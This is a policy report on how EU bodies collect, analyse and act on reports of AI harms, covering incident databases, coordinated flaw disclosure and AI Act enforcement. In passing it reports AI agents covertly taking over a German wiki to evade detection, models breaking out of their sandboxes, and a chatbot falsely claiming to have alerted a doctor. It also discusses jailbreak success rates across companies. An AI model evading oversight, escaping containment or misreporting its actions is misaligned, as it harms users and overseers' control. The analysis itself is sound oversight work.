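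If model A instead has 5 million users and the others still have 50 million, the figures become 6 reports per million users for model A and 1.2 for the rest. The same table of reports now leads to the opposite conclusion about risk. These figures are still only rates of reporting, since nobody knows how many people received the advice and did not report it.

The number of users is a rough denominator, because a chatbot can advise someone to stop medication only when medication comes up. The number of conversations about medicines would be better. If model A's maker advertises it as a health assistant, its share of such reports will be high even if it gives better medical advice than its competitors. It would be fairer to compare it only with other chatbots that people consult about their health.

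According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a reporting ratio alone cannot establish cause, show how often a harm occurs or rank products by danger. The paper also cites a study of 100 published analyses, which found that many overstated their results, especially in their abstracts. Ranking chatbots by reporting ratio would be easy and would probably mislead the public in the same way. Someone has to read the 30 conversations before publishing anything.

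### What makes AI harder than medicines

A medicine usually stays the same from month to month, whereas a company can change a chatbot overnight without telling anyone. Suppose that 25 of the 30 reports of model A advising users to stop medication concern a single week, in which users sent 100 reports about the model. Such advice would make up a quarter of that week's reports but only 5 of the 900 from the rest of the period, slightly below the share for other models. The overall ratio of 4.5 would then be too low for the version in use that week and too high for the other version.

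Drug regulators have a partial answer, because a bad batch can also cause a sudden rise in harm. They watch for changes in the number of reports over time as well as for unusual combinations. But much of the testing of these methods has used monthly summaries, and the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted about a week. An authority that screened reports monthly might discover such a problem only after the company had withdrawn the update. Daily screening would be faster, but each check would cover fewer reports and there would be more false alarms.

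Usage is also much easier to find out for medicines. Under the EU directive, manufacturers' periodic safety reports must contain sales figures and an estimate of how many people took the drug. Reports on a new product are normally due every six months for its first two years on the market. By contrast, a model provider's serious incident report under the Code of Practice does not have to include the number of people who use the model. The AI Office could ask for that figure, preferably broken down by version and by subject of conversation. Even a rough estimate would show which of the two situations above is closer to the truth.

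Drug regulators code symptoms with MedDRA, a medical dictionary that arranges terms from broad groups down to specific complaints. The European Medicines Agency says automated screening requires an agreed scheme of this kind. AI has several competing lists of harms, but none has been agreed. One official might file an AI system's advice to stop taking tablets as medical misinformation, another as flattery and a third as manipulation. If six such reports were split equally among those labels, each label would have only two, below the usual minimum of three, and the software would miss the pattern.

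Broader labels would keep the six reports together, but would also group them with hundreds of reports about wrong medical doses. A sensible solution from MedDRA is for analysts to screen at a fairly specific level and combine terms that an ordinary reporter could not be expected to tell apart. A European list for chatbots could start with a few dozen observable behaviours, such as "advised stopping medication" and "claimed to have contacted a human", and leave legal judgements about terms like "manipulation" to lawyers.

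Duplicate reports are a problem in both drug safety and AI. The European Medicines Agency assessed more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025. A chatbot user might write to the company, complain to the AI Office and post the conversation on X, and a relative might report the same incident. A conversation identifier would reveal most of these duplicates, which is another reason to ask for one.

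### Building a system around patterns

In 2025, Dai and colleagues first published their proposal for Aggregated Individual Reporting, a type of reporting system for AI. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, the organisation running the reporting system combines the reports over time to learn how the AI behaves, and certain patterns lead to action. The US system for reporting reactions to vaccines already works this way, and it helped show that myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, was unusually common in reports on COVID-19 vaccines.

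In one of their examples, a hospital collects doctors' corrections to notes written by an AI scribe. A doctor can fix each wrong note in seconds, but together the corrections might show that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital could then warn its staff and tell the supplier.

The requirement to link patterns to action is the most useful part of the proposal. If the AI Office decided in advance that, say, five independent reports in a week of advice to stop medication would prompt a request to the provider, it would not have to argue each case from scratch. But Dai and colleagues knew of no such system in mainstream use for AI, and their chatbot example is speculative. In that example, OpenAI runs the system for ChatGPT, although the company has an interest in what the analysis finds.

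Two papers from 2026 examine what can be learned from public records without such a system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the number of recorded incidents depends on how often use leads to harm, how much people use AI, and how readily they report incidents. In the paper's proposed remedy, the analyst first defines a precise question that specifies who is at risk, from what event, in what circumstances and over what period. The analyst then estimates changes in harm and in use separately, and combines the estimates.

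| | Use is growing | Use is falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating: urgent action | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating: keep watching | Receding: continue as before |

If the evidence is too poor for a rough estimate, the analyst should refuse to classify the trend. The paper's own case study shows why this rule is needed. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But by their estimate, the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because some described whole groups of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of conversations rose at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase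 is a believable measure of how much worse chatbots became in a year.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the way health agencies track epidemics. It places each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". The phase depends on the number of incidents, corrected for late reporting, divided by a measure of use, and adjusted for media attention.

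Abraham and colleagues tried this on driverless cars because California requires companies to report collisions and miles driven, which gives an independent check. The 75 incidents in their media-based data were recorded an average of 170 days late, and more than half of the months had no incidents. They concluded that statistical models could not determine the level of risk from such data, but that experts could use the models' results to judge the phase.

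For their other case, deepfakes, they estimated use from the number of "stars" that people had given eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software. This is a weak substitute for usage figures, because a star works much like a bookmark and does not show whether someone ran the program, let alone used it for fraud. The same method would not help with ChatGPT. For a chatbot, a single usage figure from the provider would be more useful than sophisticated statistical estimates.

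### The public incident databases as data

Three public collections already gather AI incidents, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accept submissions from the public, which editors review. The OECD runs the third, an automated monitor.

| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
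| Main source | News and trade media | News and trade media | News articles |
| Who selects incidents | Editors, from submissions | Editors, from submissions | Language models |
| Can the public submit? | Yes | Yes | Not yet; the OECD is developing a process |
| Best use | Finding well-documented examples | Finding examples that the others miss | Noticing a new story quickly |

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the AI Incident Database as it stood in March 2025, with 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. They warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. A handful of people, mostly its editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, so the contents partly reflect what they read. The editors seek responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one. For most entries, nobody outside the company knows what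 went wrong technically. Richards and colleagues left out AIAAIC because its data were less suitably structured, but they consider the core data in the two databases similar.

These collections are still valuable for establishing a minimum number of cases. If the AI Incident Database contains six well-documented cases of a certain harm, there have been at least six. But the collections are poor evidence of trends, and they miss complaints that never reach the news.

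Demand for conclusions about trends is still strong. Abraham and colleagues recall a blog post in which the AI Incident Database said deepfake fraud was now "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

The OECD monitor covers far more news because it is almost entirely automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor uses language models to determine whether a news event is an incident, write its summary from three articles, and look for earlier entries on the same event. The OECD does not independently check the articles. Its page gives inconsistent averages for incidents and hazards, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

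One problem is that the monitor has at least three entries for the same incident, the agents' takeover of the German wiki DseWiki in 2026.

| Entry | Date it gives | Size | Types of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, on "covert coordination" | Spring 2024 | Over 15,000 edits | Reputational |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* | From May 2023 | Over 15,000 edits | Reputational |
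| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | None in its summary | Over 18,000 messages | Reputational; economic or property |

The undated entry also includes the attack on Hugging Face and describes the nearly inactive wiki as "critical online infrastructure". A researcher relying on these summaries could count three takeovers, one in 2023, one in 2024 and one at an unknown time, and might conclude that OpenAI's agents had been taking over German wikis for years.

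The duplicates probably arose because the monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the wiki story stayed in the news for weeks. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The wrong years are harder to explain. Perhaps some articles gave the date as "in May" without a year, and the language model supplied one.

The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the case, with three news reports grouped under it and the correct year (AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*). Its editors dated the incident to 24 May 2026, near its start, rather than to September, when the story broke. A little human editing made this the better record of the incident. But the number of entries depends on how much time the editors have, so a rise may mean only that they have been working through a backlog.

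## Getting flaws fixed and made public, and what cybersecurity shows

Once reports reveal a flaw in a chatbot, the company has to fix it, and someone has to decide when to tell the public. Security researchers have dealt with both tasks in ordinary software for about three decades. Their usual method is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing.

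### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a student discovers that a hospital's appointment app lets any patient open other patients' records. Disclosure would normally go like this:

1. The student reports the problem privately to the app's maker, with enough detail to repeat it.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and names a contact.
3. Its engineers reproduce the problem and judge how serious it is.
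4. They write a fix, which the student may test.
5. The two sides agree on a publication date, ideally after most users have installed the update.
6. The maker publishes a warning, and the student is free to describe the discovery.

Makers have a reason to fix a flaw quickly when they expect it to be made public. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of fixes.

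A coordinator can help if the maker does not answer, or if several companies use the same faulty component. Without a coordinator, the first company to publish its fix might show attackers how to break into the other companies' products.

The method has already worked for an AI model. In late 2023, outside researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could reveal personal information from its training data, including phone numbers. They worked with OpenAI to get the flaw fixed before making it public, according to OAIMA's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* (2025), a reprint of a Wired article.

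### National coordinators and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's NIS2 Directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, requires each member state to choose one of its computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) as a coordinator and "trusted intermediary" between people who find flaws and companies, according to the text in RGPD's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and a European vulnerability database*. When either side asks, the team identifies the companies concerned, helps the finder and negotiates the timing of publication.

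People who find flaws can ask to remain anonymous. Germany's cybersecurity agency has a portal for anonymous reports, while Greece is still drafting its detailed rules, according to *CVD Policy*, an overview by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA also runs a European database of publicly known vulnerabilities.

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents.

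| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The first deadline is realistic because the early warning contains so little. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026) lists the warning's main fields, such as the product, its version, a summary and when the manufacturer became aware of the problem. Most of the detail can wait for the second report. The AI Code of Practice, by contrast, gives a provider up to 15 days to send its first report about serious harm to someone's health.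 If providers had to send a warning within 24 hours, the AI Office could learn of the Amsterdam user's hospital stay while OpenAI was still working out what ChatGPT had written.

The Cyber Resilience Act also covers incidents that have not yet caused harm. Under that law, an incident is severe if it harms, or "is capable of" harming, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires that harm has already occurred.

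Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer is slow to do this, the national team may inform users itself. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act does not require providers to inform users, so OpenAI could report the imaginary doctor correctly without warning anyone else who relies on ChatGPT.

### An open door that is not yet open

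Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act lets any person or organisation report vulnerabilities, threats, incidents and near misses to a national coordinator or to ENISA. The reporter does not have to allege a breach of law. If the report concerns an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the national coordinator must promptly inform the manufacturer.

The Act gives these reporters limited protection. Authorities must keep their information confidential, and the "mere act of notification" cannot increase their liability. But someone who broke into a company's server to find the flaw could still be liable for the break-in.

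ENISA opened a single reporting platform on 11 September 2026, the day the manufacturers' duties began. A manufacturer files one notification and selects the responsible national team, which passes it to teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA normally receives the notification at the same time. This should save companies from writing to as many as 27 authorities.

Members of the public cannot use the platform yet. In the August version of its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), ENISA expected to enable voluntary reporting after 11 September. By October, it had moved voluntary reporting to a "future phase" without a date and was telling people who are not manufacturers to contact their national team. Article 15, like most of the Act, applies only from 11 December 2027, so ENISA has not missed a legal deadline.

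The platform also has some problems typical of a new system. It is available only in English, and Markovic (2026) notes in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that companies still have to type each notification into a web form. The platform's 72-hour counter starts from the early warning instead of from the moment the manufacturer became aware, so the deadline it shows can be later or earlier than the legal one.

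ENISA's October page does not give the number of notifications, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028. It is too early to tell whether the platform gets flaws fixed faster.

### What a member of the public can do about a model

Even without the platform, someone who finds a security flaw is better placed than someone who finds a dangerous model behaviour.

| Question | Security flaw in software | Dangerous behaviour of a model |
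| --- | --- | --- |
| Which authority takes a report from anyone? | The national coordinator | The AI Office, but only about systems it supervises and only if the reporter alleges an infringement |
| Can the reporter stay anonymous? | Yes, on request | Not in the public complaints tool |
| Is there a procedure for near misses? | Yes, under Article 15 once it applies | No |
| Who can help the reporter to deal with the company? | The national coordinator | The AI Act names nobody |

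Some AI flaws are also security vulnerabilities, which a national coordinator could deal with. An example would be a flaw that let an outsider make an AI assistant hand over its user's private emails. The Cyber Resilience Act might apply too, particularly if the assistant is an app that people install. It is less likely to apply to a chatbot that people use only through a website, because the Act mainly covers products and the remote processing they depend on.

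The false promise of a doctor fits only the second column. No attacker is involved, so a national coordinator could reasonably reply that this is not a cybersecurity matter.

### The 2025 proposal for AI flaws

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called for a disclosure system covering AI flaws of every kind. It summarises *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper Longpre and Appel wrote with 32 others from fields including machine learning, law and security.

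The proposal has three main parts:

- Researchers would use a standard report, so that companies could compare and sort what they receive.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes and promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith.
- A coordination centre would pass reports to every company whose models might share the flaw.

The second part is needed because companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help with a weapon may therefore lose their account or face a lawsuit, even if they report the result only to the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* notes that independent evaluation of AI lacks legal protection. Many researchers report nothing or tell only one developer.

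Protection for researchers can depend on their conduct, which would help answer the fair objection a company could raise that criminals would claim to be researchers too. It can cover someone who tests only as much as necessary, leaves other people's data alone and reports promptly, and exclude someone who sells the method.

The proposal would also make developers account for what they do with the reports. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that outsiders could track whether and how a company had dealt with a flaw. The AI Office's complaints tool has no public record that would allow this.

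### What companies and the EU have adopted

The standard report exists in the form of FLARE-AI, but only a few organisations receive reports through it so far.

Legal protection has improved somewhat in the EU. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice, signatories promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential user data and following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, barring exceptional cases such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

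This helps evaluators whom a company has accepted. But the same measure lets companies set criteria for choosing evaluators, so it is doubtful whether a student who never applied could rely on the promise. An ordinary user who finds a flaw by chance is in an even weaker position.

The coordination centre does not exist. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities, but it mainly deals with software security. The companies' own channels do not fill this gap. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found many AI companies had no clearly defined disclosure channel or accepted only narrow categories of security flaws.

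In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to tell companies about methods of getting past their safeguards. The lack of a channel is especially frustrating because companies can usually fix such problems once they know about them.

### Why a model is harder to fix than an app

The student can open someone else's record in the hospital app every time they try. The maker's engineers can do the same, find the faulty line of code and check that the fix works.

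A model may give a dangerous answer on one attempt and refuse on the next four, so a company should not close a report just because it failed to repeat the behaviour in five attempts. Longpre and colleagues point out that there is no clear line between a model that has been exploited and one that has not. After a fix, people outside the company may be unable to reproduce the original problem.

A fix can also do damage. If a company blocks every conversation that mentions a certain chemical, it may prevent a few dangerous answers but also block many chemistry lessons. The flaw can return if the company then loosens the filter or releases a new model that behaves differently. Software bugs sometimes return too, but an engineer can usually write a test that detects the old bug with certainty.

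### One flaw in three companies' models

Suppose a doctoral student in Leuven finds that the same technique gets past safeguards against weapons advice in models from companies A, B and C. She tries it 200 times on each model, reports it privately and repeats the test two months later.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attempts out of 200 at first | 120 | 70 | 8 |
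| The company's response | Adds a filter within a week | Retrains the model over two months | Replies that the failure is too rare to matter |
| Successful attempts out of 200 afterwards | 0 | 6 | 8 |

Company A seems to have solved the problem, but 200 failed attempts cannot prove it. If the true success rate were 1.5%, all 200 attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. The student can therefore be reasonably confident only that the rate is below about 1.5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, she would need roughly 3,000 attempts with no successes.

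Low success rates matter because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At company C's 4%, someone who tries 50 times has an 87% chance of succeeding. Even at 1.5%, the chance is 53%. Company C's reply is therefore poor unless it can detect and block people who keep trying.

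Company B has cut the success rate of an exploit against its model from 35% to 3%. A bug in ordinary software that could still be exploited 3% of the time would count as unfixed. This is a large improvement for a model, though it may need a second safeguard.

The student would also have to fill in at least 17 required fields across the companies' security forms if the three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, by Longpre and colleagues' count. She might then learn that she had sent her finding to the wrong place, since security programmes often send reports about harmful content elsewhere. Of the three forms, only Google's has a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, information that recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

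A coordinator could take one report and inform all three companies on the same day. It could also stop company A from publicly describing its new filter while the technique still worked on company B's model. And it could keep the student's tests and ask the companies to rerun them after each major update, so they wouldn't depend on her to find the flaw again if it returned.

National cybersecurity teams might be good at this work. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an analysis of the Cyber Resilience Act, notes that networks of such teams have often overcome obstacles that hindered more political bodies. But the teams would need staff who know how to test models, and a legal mandate that covers dangerous behaviour by models as well as attacks.

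### When to tell the public

The best time to publish depends on what users and attackers could each do with the news.

Once users know that ChatGPT invents doctors, they can protect themselves, while an attacker gains almost nothing from the same information. OpenAI should therefore warn users immediately, even if it needs months to correct the model.

By contrast, a description of the Leuven student's technique could help somebody looking for weapons advice but would be of no use to most users. The same was largely true of the GPT-3.5 flaw, since people whose phone numbers were in the training data could not remove them. In such cases it makes sense to wait for a fix before publishing the method.

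After about six weeks, the student could publish that safeguards at all three companies had failed, and how often, while still withholding the technique. That would put pressure on company C without giving attackers instructions. It would carry some risk, because news that a technique exists encourages people to look for it. If company B had released its model for anyone to download, the technique might have to stay secret much longer, since B could not fix the copies already on other people's computers.

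The AI assistant that leaks emails is a harder case, because disclosing the flaw would help both users and attackers. The Cyber Resilience Act offers a sensible compromise. The company tells affected users about the danger and how to reduce it, but does not have to explain how an attack works. The AI company could advise people to disconnect their email accounts until it has fixed the flaw.

Companies may also ask for a delay only to avoid embarrassment. The Cyber Resilience Act has a useful safeguard against this in its rules on sharing reports between authorities. A manufacturer can ask for a delay, but the national team decides whether to grant it. The delay must have a cybersecurity reason and last no longer than strictly necessary. A team that withholds a report must give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the report.

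The AI Office could apply the same test when a company wants to keep an incident secret. OpenAI would have had trouble passing it in the case of the German wiki. If its staff discovered the agents' posts in June 2026, as the researchers inferred, attackers would have learned little from an early announcement, and owners of other old wikis could have checked their sites three months sooner.

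## What authorities must do with a report, and the routes under other EU laws

When someone complains to the AI Office about a chatbot, the Office may investigate the company or dismiss the complaint, and the AI Act gives the complainant little say in that decision. Other EU laws provide a stronger right to an answer or to compensation, but each covers only some of the problems that can arise in a conversation with a chatbot.

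### What Article 85 promises a complainant

Article 85, in the text that RGPD reproduces, requires authorities to take complaints into account in market surveillance and to handle them under their own "dedicated procedures".

The duty to take complaints into account comes from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. It requires authorities to choose what to check according to risk, weighing factors that include consumer complaints, likely hazards and the company's record. An authority must therefore consider the Amsterdam user's complaint, but it may decide that other products deserve attention first. RGPD's explanatory note goes further than the law by stating that the authority will investigate.

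Each authority designs its own procedure, and the AI Office's is short. The European Commission promises complainants a reference number, and a notice if the complaint falls outside the Office's remit. Its page for the public tool mentions no deadline, reasoned decision or appeal. Whistleblowers get clearer promises. According to Pingen, the Office should promptly confirm receipt and tell them within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the report. The Office could promise complainants the same without a change in the law.

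Under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to an EU institution in an official EU language must get an answer in that language. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so it must answer the Amsterdam user in Dutch. It does not have to give them a decision, and a letter of thanks might be enough.

That part of the Charter does not bind national authorities, whose duties to complainants depend on national law. Under Dutch administrative law, for example, a person directly affected by a breach can request enforcement and appeal if the authority refuses. A guest misled by the hotel chain's booking assistant might therefore have more rights against a Dutch authority than the ChatGPT user has against the AI Office.

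Article 85 offers so little because, according to the Act's recitals, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI systems harm. The best example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

| Question | Complaint to the AI Office under Article 85 | Complaint under Articles 77 and 78 of the GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the authority report on progress and outcome? | Article 85 does not require it | Yes |
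| Is there a deadline? | No | Three months to report on progress or outcome |
| Can the complainant go to court over silence? | The AI Act provides no such right | Yes, after three months |
| Can the complainant challenge a rejection in court? | The AI Act provides no such right | Yes |

Even under the GDPR, complainants have a right to an answer but not to a particular result. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that an authority that finds a breach does not always have to impose a fine or another corrective measure.

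In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a similar right for the AI Act, including a court remedy if an authority did not respond within three months. The final law left this out, which makes it hard to argue that Article 85 implies such a right.

Answering every complaint takes considerable resources. In January 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Austria's data protection authority could not refuse a person's complaints just because there had been 77 of them in about 20 months. The authority also had to show that the person was abusing the right to complain. AI may add to this burden. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's authority has asked people to send "something short and to the point". The AI Office would face the same pressure if it owed every dissatisfied user a reasoned decision.

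### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office's powers over companies are much greater than its duties to complainants. Suppose it receives a hundred credible reports that ChatGPT invents doctors, and suspects that the underlying model is a wider danger. It could take these steps:

1. It asks OpenAI for documents and figures, such as the number of conversations that contained the same false promise.
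2. It evaluates the model, if OpenAI's answers are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.
3. It demands measures, from better safeguards to the model's withdrawal from the EU market.
4. It fines OpenAI up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives these limits.

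The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. This can include every level of access the provider's employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. The Commission may do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel.

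It can also make the provider stop logging the evaluators' work where confidentiality requires this. That could protect complainants too, because OpenAI could not trace a user through prompts that evaluators had copied from their report.

In urgent cases, such as a risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting for formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

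The July 2026 amendment gave the Commission further powers over the systems it supervises, such as ChatGPT. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) lists inspections, binding commitments, fines and periodic penalty payments. The periodic payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover, according to PPC Land.

The Office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began. Well-documented complaints could help the unit decide what to test, but hundreds of vague ones would probably take more time than they saved.

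### Who takes part in a case

Once the Commission opens formal proceedings against a model provider, the provider has extensive rights and almost nobody else has any.

| Right under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Accused provider | Downstream provider that complained | Other outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To answer the preliminary findings | Yes, with at least 21 days and up to 50 pages | No | No |
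| To see the file | Yes, partly through outside advisers | No | No |
| To comment before the Commission drops the case | Not specified | Yes, if its complaint led to the proceedings | No |

The downstream provider's right to comment begins only when the Commission has opened proceedings. If the Lisbon start-up complains about a model and the Commission never opens a case, the regulation does not entitle the start-up to comment on that decision.

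An NGO can still send the Commission its test results. The regulation has no procedure for such submissions, but under it, anyone who voluntarily supplies information agrees that the accused company or its advisers may see it. In most cases, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the full documents, and the company receives versions without the confidential parts. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside advisers.

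The Commission can ask the NGO to mark each confidential passage and explain why it is confidential. If the NGO fails to do so, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission intends to disclose a passage the NGO has marked as confidential, the NGO has one week to object. An NGO with only a few employees could miss that deadline more easily than a large company with lawyers.

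These rules apply to cases about models. For cases about systems, which would include the Amsterdam user's complaint about ChatGPT, the Commission published a separate draft on 12 October 2026 and planned to adopt it by the end of the year. Rijo reports that this draft also allows only outside advisers to see the file. The Future of Life Institute asked for the draft to protect third parties better.

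The Commission has five years to impose a fine in both kinds of case. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A complaint that the AI Office sets aside in 2026 could therefore still be useful in 2029, when similar reports have arrived, if the Office has kept it in a searchable form.

### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers on 24 August 2026, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on a Spanish technology blog. Some requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Others, on copyright and transparency, were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the Office or published a summary of their training content.

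Euractiv notes that the requests came only a few weeks after a series of widely reported security incidents at AI companies. The incidents probably influenced the questions about security. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and models had broken out of theirs that summer. But the Office had only just gained its powers and might have sent similar requests anyway. The copyright questions were unrelated to the incidents.

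The link is much clearer for the requests that OpenAI and Anthropic received in October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes them as a response to several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. According to Constantin, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

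Bloomberg reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open in December or January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Earlier press reports of an "investigation" therefore seem to refer to these requests rather than formal proceedings.

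No published account attributes any of this to a complaint from a member of the public. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the main incidents themselves, though OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Outsiders discovered the agents on DseWiki and the activity on RubyGems, and the AI Office contacted OpenAI about RubyGems. The outsiders' findings may well have influenced the Office's questions, but they reached the public through publications and the press rather than a complaint form.

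There is no public record of a complaint filed through the AI Office's new tools, or of an outcome. People may have complained, but the Office treats complaints confidentially and the tools have existed for only a few months. Prospective complainants therefore have no example from which to judge whether complaining is worthwhile.

Outside reports could matter at this stage because the AI Office depends heavily on the answers that companies give to its questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. If OpenAI replied that false promises of human help had become rare, a few dozen recent conversations from users would help the Office check that claim.

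### If the AI Office does nothing

If the AI Office ignores a complaint, the complainant can turn to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration by EU institutions. Any EU citizen or resident, or any organisation with its registered office in the EU, can complain. They must first raise the problem with the institution, and must complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning about the problem. The Ombudsman does not handle complaints about national authorities.

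The Amsterdam user would have a good case before the Ombudsman if the AI Office had not replied for months despite a reminder. The case would be much weaker if the Office had answered that it was prioritising more dangerous products, because the law leaves that choice to the Office. The Ombudsman can ask the Commission for an explanation, inspect its files and recommend a better procedure, but cannot order the AI Office to investigate OpenAI. The Commission can also reject a recommendation.

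The European Ombudsman has already dealt with a case about guidance on the AI Act. *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* concerns a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about possible discrepancies between the Act and the Code of Practice. PPC Land points out that the privacy statement for the downstream channel also allows for complaint files to go to the Ombudsman.

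In theory, the user could also ask the EU courts to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. They would normally have to show that the Commission owed them a decision, but Article 85 does not clearly entitle them to one.

### One conversation under other EU laws

The Amsterdam user who spent two nights in hospital after ChatGPT claimed to have alerted a doctor might also have several routes outside the AI Act.

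| Route | Who can use it | Where to go | What can follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR complaint | The person whose data are at issue, or a non-profit organisation acting for them | A data protection authority | Correction or deletion of data; a fine |
| Digital Services Act complaint | A user of the service, or an organisation acting for them | The national Digital Services Coordinator | An order to the company; a fine |
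| Product safety report | Consumers and other interested parties | The national product safety authority, or the EU's Safety Gate website | A public warning; withdrawal or recall of the product |
| Product liability claim | The injured person | A national court | Compensation |
| Representative action | A consumer organisation that an EU country has approved | A national court | An order to stop the practice; compensation or refunds for a group |

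**Data protection.** The GDPR applies to the user's conversation because it contains personal data, but it is poorly suited to this harm. The claim about the invented doctor is mainly a false statement about what ChatGPT has done, so an authority might find no inaccurate data about the user to correct. The GDPR would be much better suited to a case where ChatGPT had falsely told other people that the user had a criminal record.

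The GDPR could still help the user obtain evidence. They can ask OpenAI for a copy of their personal data, including the conversation, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, the user could make a straightforward complaint to the Dutch data protection authority, which would probably have to involve its Irish counterpart because OpenAI's European company is based in Ireland. A court can award compensation for a breach of the GDPR, but the authority cannot.

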